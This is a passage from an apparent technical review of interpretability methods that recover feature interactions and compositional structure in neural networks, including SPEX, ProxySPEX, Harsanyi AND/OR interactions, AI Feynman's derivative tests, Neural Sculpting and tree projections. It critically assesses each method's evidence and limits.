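Switching one word at a time would take as many repetitions as there are words. Kang and colleagues instead choose the switched sets from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications, so the method also tolerates some wrong clues. For reviews of 216 to 466 words, 45 switched sets are enough. The whole procedure uses three independent draws of the eight random sets, for a total of 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 runs.

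Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs on random masks that the recovered coefficients explain. They compared SPEX with formulas that give each feature one score:

| Task and input length | SPEX | Best one-score-per-feature formula | Average number of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
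| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| Questions about several articles (HotpotQA), 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP), 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 57 |

The advantage on long DROP passages is small, and half of the variation there remains unexplained. Kang and colleagues note that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse.

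Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a language model from 2024. In a changed version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. They found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

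### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduced the number by assuming that strong interactions usually contain smaller strong ones. ProxySPEX has five steps:

1. Mask each feature at random with a probability of one half, and run the model on many such inputs. In the experiments, an input of n features received between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 words.
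2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees built in sequence, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Every branch depends on whether one feature is present.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy on film reviews and image captions.
5. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the model's outputs, if this lowers the error in cross-validation.

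The third step starts at the ends of each tree. An end node has only one coefficient, for the empty set, which equals the node's value. At a branch on feature i, let L and R be the coefficients of the subtrees for i masked and i present. For every group S in either subtree,

F(S) = (L(S) + R(S))/2 and F(S with i) = (L(S) − R(S))/2.

A tree for x1 AND x2 might branch first on x1. If x1 is masked, the value is 0. If x1 is present, the tree branches on x2, which gives coefficients of 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for {2}. Combining the two sides gives 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for {1}, −1/4 for {2} and 1/4 for {1,2}, so the pair and both of its members have nonzero coefficients. Because fitted trees tend to produce nested coefficients in this way, nesting in ProxySPEX's output is weak evidence that the model's interactions are nested.

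Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that sets most weights to zero. Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's, depending on the number of runs. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped. Removing the features that ProxySPEX selected also changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those that LASSO selected.

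ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally faithful results. Fitting the trees also takes time, so ProxySPEX was only about three times faster on DistilBERT, a small language model that rated film reviews, and about five times faster on the image-caption model CLIP.

### The Direct Subset Rate

Butler and colleagues defined the Direct Subset Rate to measure nesting among the feature groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients. For each group, the analyst calculates what fraction of its subsets with one feature fewer are also among those k groups. The rate is the average of these fractions, with the empty set's fraction set to 1.

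Suppose the list is the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. The empty set scores 1. Removing the only feature from {1} or {2} leaves the empty set, which is on the list, so both also score 1. Removing 3 from {1,3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which isn't, so {1,3} scores 1/2. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from two tasks, rating film reviews with DistilBERT and matching photographs to captions with CLIP. They ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9, then calculated the rate for lists of different lengths. It was always above 80%. Since SPEX identifies each coefficient separately, the nesting is not a by-product of fitting trees.

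The rate is still hard to interpret because it can be high even when there are no interactions. In the additive function 4x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4, the five non-zero coefficients belong to the empty set and the four single features, so the rate for k = 5 is 100%. Single features always score 1 if the empty set is on the list, so only the pair in the 7/8 example could have had a different score.

Suppose the 100 largest coefficients for a 300-word review belong to the empty set, 79 single words and 20 pairs. The rate would be 80% even if none of the 79 words appeared in any pair. If the pairs were random, each member would have a 79/300 chance of being one of those words, and the expected rate would be about 85%. A fair test would therefore compare the measured rate with the rate for random groups of the same sizes. It would also be useful to report the rate separately for pairs, triples and larger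 groups, and to let the random groups reuse each word as often as the real ones do, since influential words may appear in many interactions.

Neither the main text nor the appendix of *ProxySPEX* includes such a control. The appendix includes two other measures. The Staircase Rate is the share of groups that can be built from the empty set by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate group also on the list. It was nearly 100%. The Strong Hierarchy Rate counts a group only if all of its subsets are on the list. It fell somewhat as the list grew longer, though Butler and colleagues still considered it strong evidence for a hierarchy. Both measures also count single features as successes, so they need the same control.

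SPEX may also favour small groups. Its basic decoder is guaranteed to identify a group only if the number of features in the group plus the number of wrong clues is at most five. This guarantee allows four wrong clues for a single word but none for a five-word group. Kang and colleagues add a second decoder that tries several likely corrections, which should reduce this difference but may not remove it.

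A fit can also meet the threshold while missing some groups. An R² threshold of 0.9 allows up to a tenth of the variation to go unexplained. If 100 recovered coefficients explain the other 90%, each explains 0.9% on average, so a single missing group could be stronger than most of the recovered ones.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with artificial functions. Butler and colleagues built one function from ten random groups of five features, with no coefficients for smaller groups, and a second, nested function in which every subset of such groups also had a coefficient. Boosted trees did much better than LASSO, random forests and small neural networks on the nested function, but poorly on the first. They were also the best of the four on film reviews, which suggests that the real model is more like the nested function. However, boosted trees might also do well if the model mostly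 used single words and pairs.

The nesting rates were measured in a small text classifier and an image-caption model, so they don't show that language models in general have hierarchical interactions. Butler and colleagues used Llama models that generate text for HotpotQA and DROP (the main text and the appendix name different versions), but they reported no nesting rates for them. A model can also have nested Fourier coefficients without having nested Harsanyi effects.

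### Why small interactions can help training

There is a theoretical reason to expect nested Fourier coefficients in trained networks. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions such as

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3,

where each input is −1 or 1. Products of these inputs are parity functions, so the Fourier coefficients of {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3} are all 1. Each group is one feature larger than the one before, like a step on a staircase.

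Gradient training adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. If the target is x1x2x3 alone and all inputs are random, no single feature or pair has any correlation with the target. The network gets almost no signal about which features to combine. In the staircase function, x1 does correlate with the target, so the network can learn it first and build on it:

| Network's output | Remaining error | Next useful term |
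|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | x1 |
| x1 | x1x2 + x1x2x3 | x1x2, from the learned x1 and the input x2 |
| x1 + x1x2 | x1x2x3 | x1x2x3, from the learned x1x2 and the input x3 |

The difference becomes large with more features. There are about 30 million possible groups of ten among 30 features, but a learner that adds one feature at a time has at most 30 options at each of the ten steps.

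Abbe and colleagues tested this case with a five-layer ResNet, a network in which shortcuts carry values past some layers. The network learned the ten-step staircase almost perfectly, and the coefficients of the smaller interactions appeared before those of the larger ones. With the same settings, it learned nothing useful when the target was only the product of the same ten inputs.

Their theorem covers any function that satisfies two conditions. Every non-zero coefficient must have a magnitude between 1/M and M, for some number M greater than 1. Every group of two or more features with a non-zero coefficient must contain a group with one feature fewer whose coefficient is also non-zero. The four-input function (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) qualifies with M = 16, because all of its coefficients are non-zero and the smallest has magnitude 1/16. Three-way parity does not qualify, because its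 coefficients for pairs are all zero.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can, with high probability, learn functions of this kind to any chosen accuracy. The time and number of examples needed grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of non-zero coefficients and M. The proof assumes independent inputs that are equally likely to be −1 or 1. It also uses an unusual network whose units square their inputs and have sparse random connections. Training proceeds one layer and one unit at a time, adds small random changes to the weights and removes small weights afterwards.

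Squaring makes it easy to multiply two values. When x1 and x2 are each either −1 or 1, (x1 + x2)²/2 − 1 equals x1x2, so one unit can combine a term the network has already learned with a new input. Based on their experiments, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary ResNets trained by gradient descent can also learn these functions efficiently.

According to the theorem, nesting makes a function easier to learn, but this doesn't imply that every function a network learns is nested. The theorem also concerns the whole function on random inputs, while the Direct Subset Rate concerns masked versions of one input.

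A large interaction can also provide its own staircase, because an AND has a nonzero Fourier coefficient for every subset of its features. With five features, each coefficient has a magnitude of 1/32, so the AND satisfies the theorem's condition with M = 32. A network could learn the AND by building up from smaller subsets, even though no smaller group has a Harsanyi effect. This gets harder as the group grows, because an AND of 20 features needs an M of over a million.

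### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has a separate research programme based on Harsanyi effects. Reading each effect as an AND makes an OR look complicated, because an OR of three features has seven Harsanyi effects, one for every non-empty subset.

In later work, including Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, the group divides the value function into two parts, v_and and v_or. The AND interactions are the Harsanyi effects of v_and. The OR interactions are

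I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_or(N without T),

where N is the full set of features and the sum runs over all subsets T of S. An OR interaction contributes to the output when at least one of its features is present. There are infinitely many ways to divide v, so the method chooses the division that makes the magnitudes of all the interactions add up to as little as possible.

Allowing OR interactions can shorten a description considerably. The function g = (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) has nine non-zero Harsanyi effects, but three OR interactions are enough to describe it: +1 for {1,2}, +1 for {3,4} and −1 for all four features. The function f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) still needs its original three AND interactions, because its OR joins two groups of features and an OR interaction can only join single features.

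The And-Or graph of Ren and colleagues shortens the description in another way, by giving shared subsets their own nodes. For example, it can rewrite {4,5,6} as 4 with a node β for {5,6}. The algorithm adds nodes one at a time as long as each one shortens the total description, which includes both the nodes and the groups built from them. The top node is called an OR, but it adds up the effects below it.

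This hierarchy differs from the nesting that the Direct Subset Rate measures. The pair {5,6} can get its own node even if its Harsanyi effect is zero, because the node depends only on how often the pair occurs in larger groups. The graph therefore can't show that large interactions contain smaller ones.

Ren and colleagues checked the extracted groups on formulas such as x1x3 + x3x4x5 + x4x6, whose three products they took as the correct answer. Their method recovered all the groups, while the Shapley interaction index had an overlap of 0.61 with the correct answer. However, with inputs of 0 or 1 and baselines of 0, the products in a formula are its Harsanyi effects by definition, so another score could hardly have done better. On networks trained to compute similar functions, their method's overlap was 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index. That result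 is more informative because the networks could have learned something else.

### When interactions are sparse

A short list of interactions is only possible if most effects are close to zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that this follows from three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M features.
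- On average, the output for the correct answer does not fall when more features are present.
- The average output does not fall too quickly when features are masked. With m′ features present, it must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m present, for some constant p.

Under these conditions, the number of strong interactions of order k grows no faster than roughly n^(p+δ), where n is the number of features and δ is a correction from the proof. The bound also depends on the threshold for calling an interaction strong and on how much positive and negative effects cancel. If they cancel almost completely, the bound becomes much weaker.

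The conditions were checked on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. An interaction counted as strong if its magnitude was at least 5% of the largest one. On average, the models had 29 to 51 strong interactions out of a possible 1,024, while the theorem's upper bound was 184 to 293.

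The measurements are stronger evidence of sparsity than the theorem, which allows more than a quarter of all groups to be strong in one model. For these ten-word inputs, M was 9, so the first condition excluded only the interaction among all ten words. The theorem does not cover sentences that failed the second condition, but they also had few strong interactions, with averages of 43 to 80.

Some functions, such as parity (whether the number of features present is odd or even) and random noise, break the conditions and are not sparse. A Harsanyi effect of d features adds and subtracts 2^d outputs, so if the errors in those outputs are independent, the effect's error variance is 2^d times that of a single output. If each output's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in a five-way effect has a standard deviation of about 0.57.

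Kang and colleagues criticise Harsanyi effects for amplifying noise, and say that an earlier algorithm that searched for them directly failed in practice. They first estimate Fourier coefficients, which do not amplify noise, and then convert them. The Shanghai group also acknowledges the problem. It estimates small errors in the outputs and removes them before calculating the interactions, which produces a sparser list. This helps if the removed part is noise, but it could also hide many weak interactions that the network uses.

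Ren and colleagues also respond to a broader criticism of explanations made after training, citing Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations can cause harm in high-stakes decisions, and Ghassemi and colleagues, who called the use of such explanations in medical decisions a false hope. Ren and colleagues reply that a small number of interactions can reproduce a network's output however an analyst masks the input. But in the same paper, they object to earlier simplified models because matching a network's outputs does not guarantee that a model uses the same inference patterns as the network. That objection also applies to a list of interactions, which is itself a simplified model fitted to outputs.

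Even a perfect proof of sparsity would not establish nesting. The Harsanyi effects of f, for example, are sparse but not nested.

### The order in which networks learn interactions

*Towards the Dynamics* tracks interactions during training in image, text and 3D-shape classifiers. Before training, medium-sized groups of features accounted for most of the interaction strength. In the first phase of training, medium and large interactions weakened while small ones strengthened. In the second phase, the networks gradually learned larger interactions. This phase began at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to widen, and Ren and colleagues interpret large interactions as a sign of overfitting.

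To explain this order, they treat the network as a weighted sum of AND terms. They assume that each term has random noise whose variance doubles with every additional feature, and that the noise decreases during training. For a single term with d features considered alone, their equations reduce to

learned weight = final weight / (1 + 4^d σ²),

where σ² is the noise level. When σ² is 0.01, a one-feature term has reached 96% of its final weight and a five-feature term only 9%. When σ² falls to 0.0001, the five-feature term reaches 91%.

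The proof shows that networks learn small interactions first if this description of training is correct. In the experiments, the calculated distributions closely matched the measured ones. But Ren and colleagues took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the noise level that best fitted each stage. The match therefore shows that a single changing number, the noise level, can describe much of the shift from small to large interactions, but not that the calculation can predict what a network will learn.

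Both this theory and that of Abbe and colleagues predict that networks learn small interactions first, but for different reasons. On a staircase, the network uses a small interaction to find a larger one. In the noise model, the network learns large interactions more slowly only because they are noisier, and a five-way AND would appear late even if none of its subsets had an effect. So the order of learning can't show whether small interactions helped the network find large ones. A more direct test would be to remove the small interactions from the target function and see whether the network still learns the large ones.

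### Interactions shared by language models

If strong interactions reflect something useful about language, separately trained models should learn some of the same ones. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared open models from several families, including Qwen, LLaMA, Phi and Gemma, on financial texts and WikiText. For each prompt, they extracted the AND and OR interactions, usually 50 to 150 per model, that affected the score of a particular next token. They counted an interaction as shared if two models had it with the same sign.

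Models often shared interactions, and more advanced models shared more of them. The shared ones tended to involve fewer tokens and accounted for most of the token's score. The positive and negative effects of the unshared ones largely cancelled out. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on common inference patterns, and that many of the unshared interactions behave like noise.

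Some of these differences would arise by chance. Ten input units form 45 pairs but 252 groups of five. If two models each had 20 strong pairs and 20 strong groups of five, chosen at random, they would share on average about nine pairs but fewer than two groups of five, even without requiring the signs to match. Shared interactions would therefore be smaller on average even if the models were unrelated.

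The rule about signs has a similar effect on cancellation. Suppose that 60% of the interactions in each model are positive, all have the same strength, and the signs in one model are independent of those in the other. Among the interactions whose signs match, 69% would be positive, so they would cancel less than the full set does. Those with opposite signs would be half positive and half negative in each model, so they would cancel completely. To show that the models agree more than chance would predict, the overlap would have to exceed that between random groups of the same sizes with shuffled signs.

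## Recovering the sub-functions a network composes

An interaction score for {1,2} shows that x1 and x2 affect the output jointly, but not that the function combines them into one value, h(x1,x2), and depends on them only through that value, as composition requires. Researchers look for evidence of composition in the derivatives of the output, the connections between units, and the values that units take. Two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives, but their connections and internal values may have little in common.

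### Ratios of derivatives

Suppose a network computes y = (x1x2 + x3x4)² for positive inputs. If u stands for x1x2 + x3x4, then

- ∂y/∂x1 = 2u · x2
- ∂y/∂x2 = 2u · x1
- ∂y/∂x3 = 2u · x4

Changing x3 or x4 changes u, which multiplies the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 by the same factor, so their ratio stays at x2/x1. If a function uses x1 and x2 only through a single value h(x1,x2), this ratio never depends on the other inputs, because each derivative is the corresponding derivative of h times a shared factor. The ratio for x1 and x3 is x2/x4, which changes with x2 and x4, so no single value can summarise that pair.

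Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, use this property to find formulas that fit tables of numbers, a task called symbolic regression. They train a network on the table and then study the network's gradient, which is the list of its derivatives. For each proposed group of features, they hold the group's values fixed, take the other features' values from other rows of the table, and check whether the gradient for the group keeps its direction. Their measure is

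V = 1 − the largest eigenvalue of the average of v vᵀ,

where v is the group's gradient scaled to length 1. For two features, V lies between 0 and 1/2. In the example, V is 0 for {1,2}. For {1,3}, two rows with (x2,x4) equal to (2,1) and (1,2) give gradients in the ratios 2:1 and 1:2, and V is 0.1.

The algorithm calculates V for every group of up to three features and selects the group with the smallest median V. Some group always has the smallest median, even if the function has no composition, so the algorithm also tests candidates by moving from a data point to another point where the proposed h has the same value and measuring how much the output changes.

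Related tests look for sums and products. In this table, A and B are groups with no features in common:

| Property | Form of the function | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Additive separability | g(A) + h(B) | The mixed second derivative is zero for every pair with one feature in A and one in B |
| Multiplicative separability | g(A) × h(B) | The same, for the logarithm of the output's magnitude |
| Generalised separability | F(g(A) + h(B)) | The ratio of the two features' derivatives is a function of A times a function of B |
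| Generalised symmetry | g(h(A), B) | The direction of the gradient for A does not depend on B |

The mixed second derivative of y with respect to x1 and x3 is 2x2x4, and that of log y is −2x2x4/u². Neither is zero, so y is not a sum or a product of a part from {1,2} and a part from {3,4}. But the ratio x2/x4 is x2 times 1/x4, so y passes the third test, which means it is some function of a sum of two such parts.

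Udrescu and colleagues test additive separability with larger changes in the inputs instead of second derivatives. They choose four points that form a rectangle and predict the output at one corner from the other three. The test uses the same subtraction as a pairwise Harsanyi effect, but repeats it from many starting points instead of one baseline.

Derivatives are less useful for inputs that can only be 0 or 1. The function f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) can be extended to values in between as x1x2 + x3x4 − x1x2x3x4, and the ratio of its derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 is again x2/x1. But if a network is trained only on zeros and ones, its derivatives at values in between may be a poor guide to how it handles real inputs. Words raise the same problem, because no word lies halfway between "good" and a mask token.

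### Building the tree

*KAN 2.0* includes a tree converter that applies these tests repeatedly. It first looks for groups with generalised symmetry, starting with pairs and moving to larger groups, and then checks each one for a more specific property. For y, the only pairs that pass are {1,2} and {3,4}, and no group of three passes. The tree therefore has two inner nodes, both products, and a root that applies a function to their sum.

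A deeper example is

((x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)²)² + ((x5² + x6²)² + (x7² + x8²)²)².

Here four pairs pass, and so do {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}, which each contain two of those pairs. Eight features have 246 groups of two to seven members, and the number roughly doubles with each extra feature. The groups that pass may also not form a single tree. In x1 + x2 + x3, for example, every pair passes, and the pairs overlap.

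The converter works on any smooth function, including a trained network. It found the correct trees for two simple formulas, both in KANs (networks whose connections apply learned one-variable functions) and in ordinary dense networks. While learning sin(x1)/√(x2² + x3²), both kinds of network first appeared to be a product of three one-variable functions. The correct structure, which groups x2 and x3, appeared only later in training. An undertrained network can therefore look more modular than the function it is learning. Udrescu and colleagues expect a network that has fitted noise to look less modular than the function, since noise rarely has a modular structure.

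### Noise and thresholds

A trained network almost never passes these tests exactly, so the analyst has to decide how much deviation to allow. For generalised separability, Udrescu and colleagues use a score that is 0 for a perfect match and accept a median score below 0.1. *KAN 2.0* warns that the tree can change with the threshold and with the random seed used in training. *KAN-SR* (2025), which reuses the tests from the original AI Feynman, adds that splitting a problem according to a network's outputs can introduce further approximation error.

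Second derivatives are especially prone to error because training only fits the outputs. Adding ε sin(x/ε) to a function changes its output by at most ε but can change its second derivative by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 0.01. In ReLU networks, every pair of features would pass the test for additive separability because the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Udrescu and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions for tests of this kind and use tanh in their own network.

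In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) report that the additive test becomes unreliable when second derivatives have errors of about 10%. They use a network designed to have accurate derivatives. On standard physics formulas, the median error in its mixed derivatives was about 1,200 times smaller than an ordinary dense network's, or 370 times smaller when the dense network was given extra training. Using the specially designed network, they recovered all 120 formulas in the noiseless AI Feynman benchmark, which no earlier method had done.

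These errors are differences between the network and the true formula. An analyst who wants to understand an existing network can calculate its derivatives almost exactly. If a mixed derivative is small but not zero, the network itself is only approximately separable. Replacing it with a more accurate network could help recover the formula but would not explain the original network.

Udrescu and colleagues also tested their method on noisy data. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the outputs, it recovered 73 of 100 formulas. Another 15 needed the noise reduced to 0.01, ten to 0.001 and two to 0.0001. These counts don't measure how often the method grouped the inputs correctly, because it can find short formulas by brute force, without any grouping, and can miss a formula despite a correct grouping. In one failure, it correctly separated α from β but could not work out the complicated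 expression in α. Results on 12 formulas chosen for their modular structure are more informative. The earlier version of AI Feynman solved five, and the new one solved all 12.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression*, extend the tests to groups that share features. A function of the form g(x1,x2) + h(x2,x3) satisfies

f(x1,x2,x3) = f(x1,x2,c3) + f(c1,x2,x3) − f(c1,x2,c3),

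where c1 and c3 are constants. The selector that outputs x1 when x2 is 1 and x3 when x2 is 0 passes this test, although no merge tree can show both of its overlapping pairs.

Deng and colleagues also describe two limits. The ratio test cannot distinguish a sum inside an outer function from a product, because a product can be rewritten as the exponential of a sum of logarithms. If one part uses only features that the other part also uses, there are infinitely many ways to divide the function, and no test of inputs and outputs can show which one a network computes. For example, x1x2 + x2 is the sum of x1x2 and x2, but also of x1x2 + 5x2 and −4x2.

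### One function, two networks

A function can be a composition even if no unit in the network computes its parts. Consider two networks for y = (x1x2 + x3x4)², each with four hidden units that square a weighted sum of the inputs:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (x1 + x2)² | (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)² |
| Unit 2 | (x3 + x4)² | (x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)² |
| Unit 3 | (x1 − x2)² | (x1 − x2 + x3 − x4)² |
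| Unit 4 | (x3 − x4)² | (x1 − x2 − x3 + x4)² |
| Connections from the inputs | 8 | 16 |

Each network adds units 1 and 2, subtracts units 3 and 4, divides the result by 4 (network A) or 8 (network B), and squares it. The outputs are identical for every input, so both networks pass the derivative tests for {1,2} and {3,4}.

Neither network has a unit for x1x2. In network A, subtracting unit 3 from unit 1 and dividing by 4 gives x1x2, so a simple probe could recover it. No probe could recover it from network B, because the hidden units have the values 100, 16, 4 and 0 for both (1,2,3,4) and (3,4,1,2), although x1x2 is 2 for the first input and 12 for the second. Network B's hidden layer contains enough information to find x1x2 + x3x4, but not either product alone.

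In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) similarly distinguish "task modularity", dividing an objective into smaller objectives, from "model modularity", dividing the system that achieves it. Derivative tests can establish task modularity for the function a network has learned, but showing that the network's own parts match that division requires evidence from inside the network.

### Modules in the connections

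In Patil and colleagues' experiment with two separate pairs of inputs, the weights of deeper networks did not reflect the separation. The researchers measured the link between an input and an output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and adding up the products. They then tested whether the links between unrelated inputs and outputs were weaker than the others.

A second task tested whether networks reuse intermediate values. It had 16 outputs, all of which could be calculated from three intermediate values in one layer and two in the next. A network with hidden layers of only three and two units could learn the task. But in wider networks, it took nearly all the units in each layer to account for 90% of the total path weight, so the connections showed no sign of three or two shared values.

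Their method, Neural Sculpting, therefore removes as much of the network as possible before looking for modules:

1. Train the network, remove the hidden units whose removal is estimated to affect the loss least, and train again. Repeat until accuracy falls below that of the original network.
2. Go back to the last network that was accurate enough and continue with smaller steps, until removing even one more unit lowers accuracy.
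3. Remove connections in the same way, starting with the smallest weights.

The order in which units and connections are removed matters. Removing only connections revealed the separate inputs in the first task. In the second task, it usually reduced the later layer to two important units but did not reduce the earlier layer to three. Patil and colleagues suggest that early pruning taksome connections from every unit, leaving none with enough to compute a value that depends on all the inputs. When they removed units first, the networks showed both the separation and the reuse.

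To find modules in the remaining network, the method lists the later units that each unit can reach. It then clusters the units in each layer that have similar lists, choosing the number of clusters by comparing the distances within them with a random baseline. Finally, it merges a cluster with one in the next layer if most connections leaving the first go to the second and most connections entering the second come from the first. Both shares must be at least 90% in the Boolean tasks and 60% in the tasks with images.

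In network A, x1 and x2 reach the same two hidden units, and x3 and x4 reach the other two, so this procedure can separate the two pairs of inputs. But all four hidden units lead to the same output, so their lists don't distinguish the units used for {1,2} from those used for {3,4}. In network B, every input reaches every unit, so the procedure cannot separate anything.

Patil and colleagues tested four kinds of Boolean function, using 36 networks for each to cover every combination of three widths, three depths and four random seeds. Success rates were high when the network was deeper than the graph that defined the function. They also rose when more outputs used a sub-function, and fell when two sub-functions shared more of their inputs. On a function with five levels, deep enough networks could reveal the separate input functions, a shared middle function and the output functions. Shallower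 networks merged the middle and output functions into one module.

In several of the failures, the network produced a different graph that also computes the function correctly but needs two to six more connections. In others, Patil and colleagues could not match the network's structure to any valid graph.

They also built two tasks from MNIST digits. In one, the network received two images and had to classify both. The method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 networks. This is an easy case because each answer depends on only one image.

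In the other task, the network had to convert two digits to binary numbers and calculate three Boolean functions of them. The method usually found the three output modules, but it found separate modules for the two images only in deeper networks. Even in those networks, it often put the middle layers into a single module. Patil and colleagues suspect that the networks were still too shallow. The clustering rule may also contribute, because units that process different digits can have the same list of later units if all the outputs use both digits.

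### Whether pruning reveals structure or creates it

Neural Sculpting retrains the network after every round of pruning, so the final weights can be very different from the original ones. In network B, all the weights from the inputs are 1 or −1, so their sizes don't indicate which connections to remove. Removing half of them would change the function unless the other weights also changed. Retraining might then lead to network A, whose connections separate {1,2} from {3,4}. The result would correctly describe the function but not how network B computes it.

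Patil and colleagues say that removing units conditions a network to learn reused sub-functions. That suits their goal of uncovering the structure of a task. But for someone auditing an existing network, the modules are evidence only that a sparse network can do the same task. The audited network may not have those modules.

For each network, Patil and colleagues tried 70 combinations of pruning settings and kept the sparsest result. They explored the pruning and clustering settings on tasks whose structure they knew. An analyst with an unfamiliar task would have to choose between merging thresholds such as 60% and 90% without knowing which gives the right modules.

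In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) freeze a trained network's weights and search for a small set of them that can perform one part of the task with the other weights removed. In a network trained to add or multiply, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

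They also trained networks to calculate a + b and c + d from separate inputs, and found that the networks learned addition twice instead of reusing it. When they removed the weights needed for a + b, a feed-forward network's accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, but it still got c + d right 94% of the time. A recurrent network's accuracy fell to 2% on a + b and stayed at 100% on c + d.

This does not contradict the reuse that Patil and colleagues found after pruning. In their tasks, several outputs use the same value calculated from the same inputs. Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network applies the same operation to different inputs, which Patil and colleagues explicitly treat as a separate question. The method of Csordás and colleagues freezes the weights, which makes it better suited to auditing an existing network. However, the analyst has to specify the sub-function in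 advance, so the method can test a proposed hierarchy but can't discover one.

### Comparing phrases with and without context

If a network builds the meaning of a sentence from its phrases, its internal representation of "red apples" should not depend on the rest of the sentence. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, use this idea to find trees. For every continuous span of words, they calculate two vectors. The first combines the final-layer vectors of the span's words when the transformer reads the whole sentence. For the second, they block the span's words from using information outside the span. The distance between the two vectors measures how much the span depends on its context.

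They then look for the tree whose spans have the smallest total distance. For example, suppose that the distances for "red apples are delicious" are:

| Span | Distance |
|---|---|
| red apples | 0.1 |
| apples are | 0.4 |
| are delicious | 0.2 |
| red apples are | 0.3 |
| apples are delicious | 0.3 |

The tree that joins "red apples" with "are delicious" has a total of 0.3, while the other four binary trees have totals between 0.4 and 0.7. The single words and the full sentence appear in every tree, so they don't affect the choice. An exact search can run in polynomial time, but Murty and colleagues used a faster greedy search that splits the sentence from the top down.

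They proved that the smallest total distance is an upper bound on the error of the best tree-shaped approximation to the transformer. A tree-shaped network calculates each phrase's vector only from the vectors of its two parts. A large enough one can output the context-free vector for every span in a given set of sentences, so its error equals the total distance. The best tree-shaped network's error can't be larger than that.

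A small total therefore guarantees that a good tree-shaped approximation exists. One may still exist when the total is large, unless the context-free vectors are the best single summaries of how each span is represented across sentences. Murty and colleagues found that this condition approximately held. The guarantee covers only the sentences used in the calculation, because the tree-shaped network in the proof could memorise a vector for each span.

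To measure how tree-like a transformer is, one can subtract the total span distance for the best tree from the average total for random trees. A network that ignores context completely has a distance of zero for every span, so it scores zero. If the search for the best tree is exact, the score cannot be negative, even for an untrained network, so a positive score alone is not evidence of learning.

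The main experiments used transformers that convert sentences or instructions into a formal output. The datasets were COGS (artificial English sentences), M-PCFGSET (nested operations on lists) and GeoQuery (questions about US geography). Each transformer had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training. The exception was a four-layer encoder trained on GeoQuery.

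On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the trees also became more similar to the true grammatical trees. Murty and colleagues measured this with unlabelled F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the groups in two trees match. However, the method had some help from the correct trees, because Murty and colleagues compared its trees with them to choose the layer at which it starts to block outside words.

The results were weaker when Murty and colleagues trained encoders to guess hidden words, as in BERT. None of the five encoders moved closer to the correct grammar. Three became more tree-like according to the main text, but two according to a caption. Murty and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not produce tree-structured computation when data is limited. Large language models also learn by predicting words, but from far more text, so the experiment does not settle whether their computation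 becomes tree-structured.

Murty and colleagues checked the trees by adding noise to one word and measuring the effect on another. In six of the eight encoders, the effect was larger when the two words belonged to the same group in the tree than when they did not, even at the same distance in the sentence. With random trees, there was little difference. Because the method is designed to find groups that depend little on outside words, this result mainly shows that the method works as intended and is weaker as independent evidence of composition.

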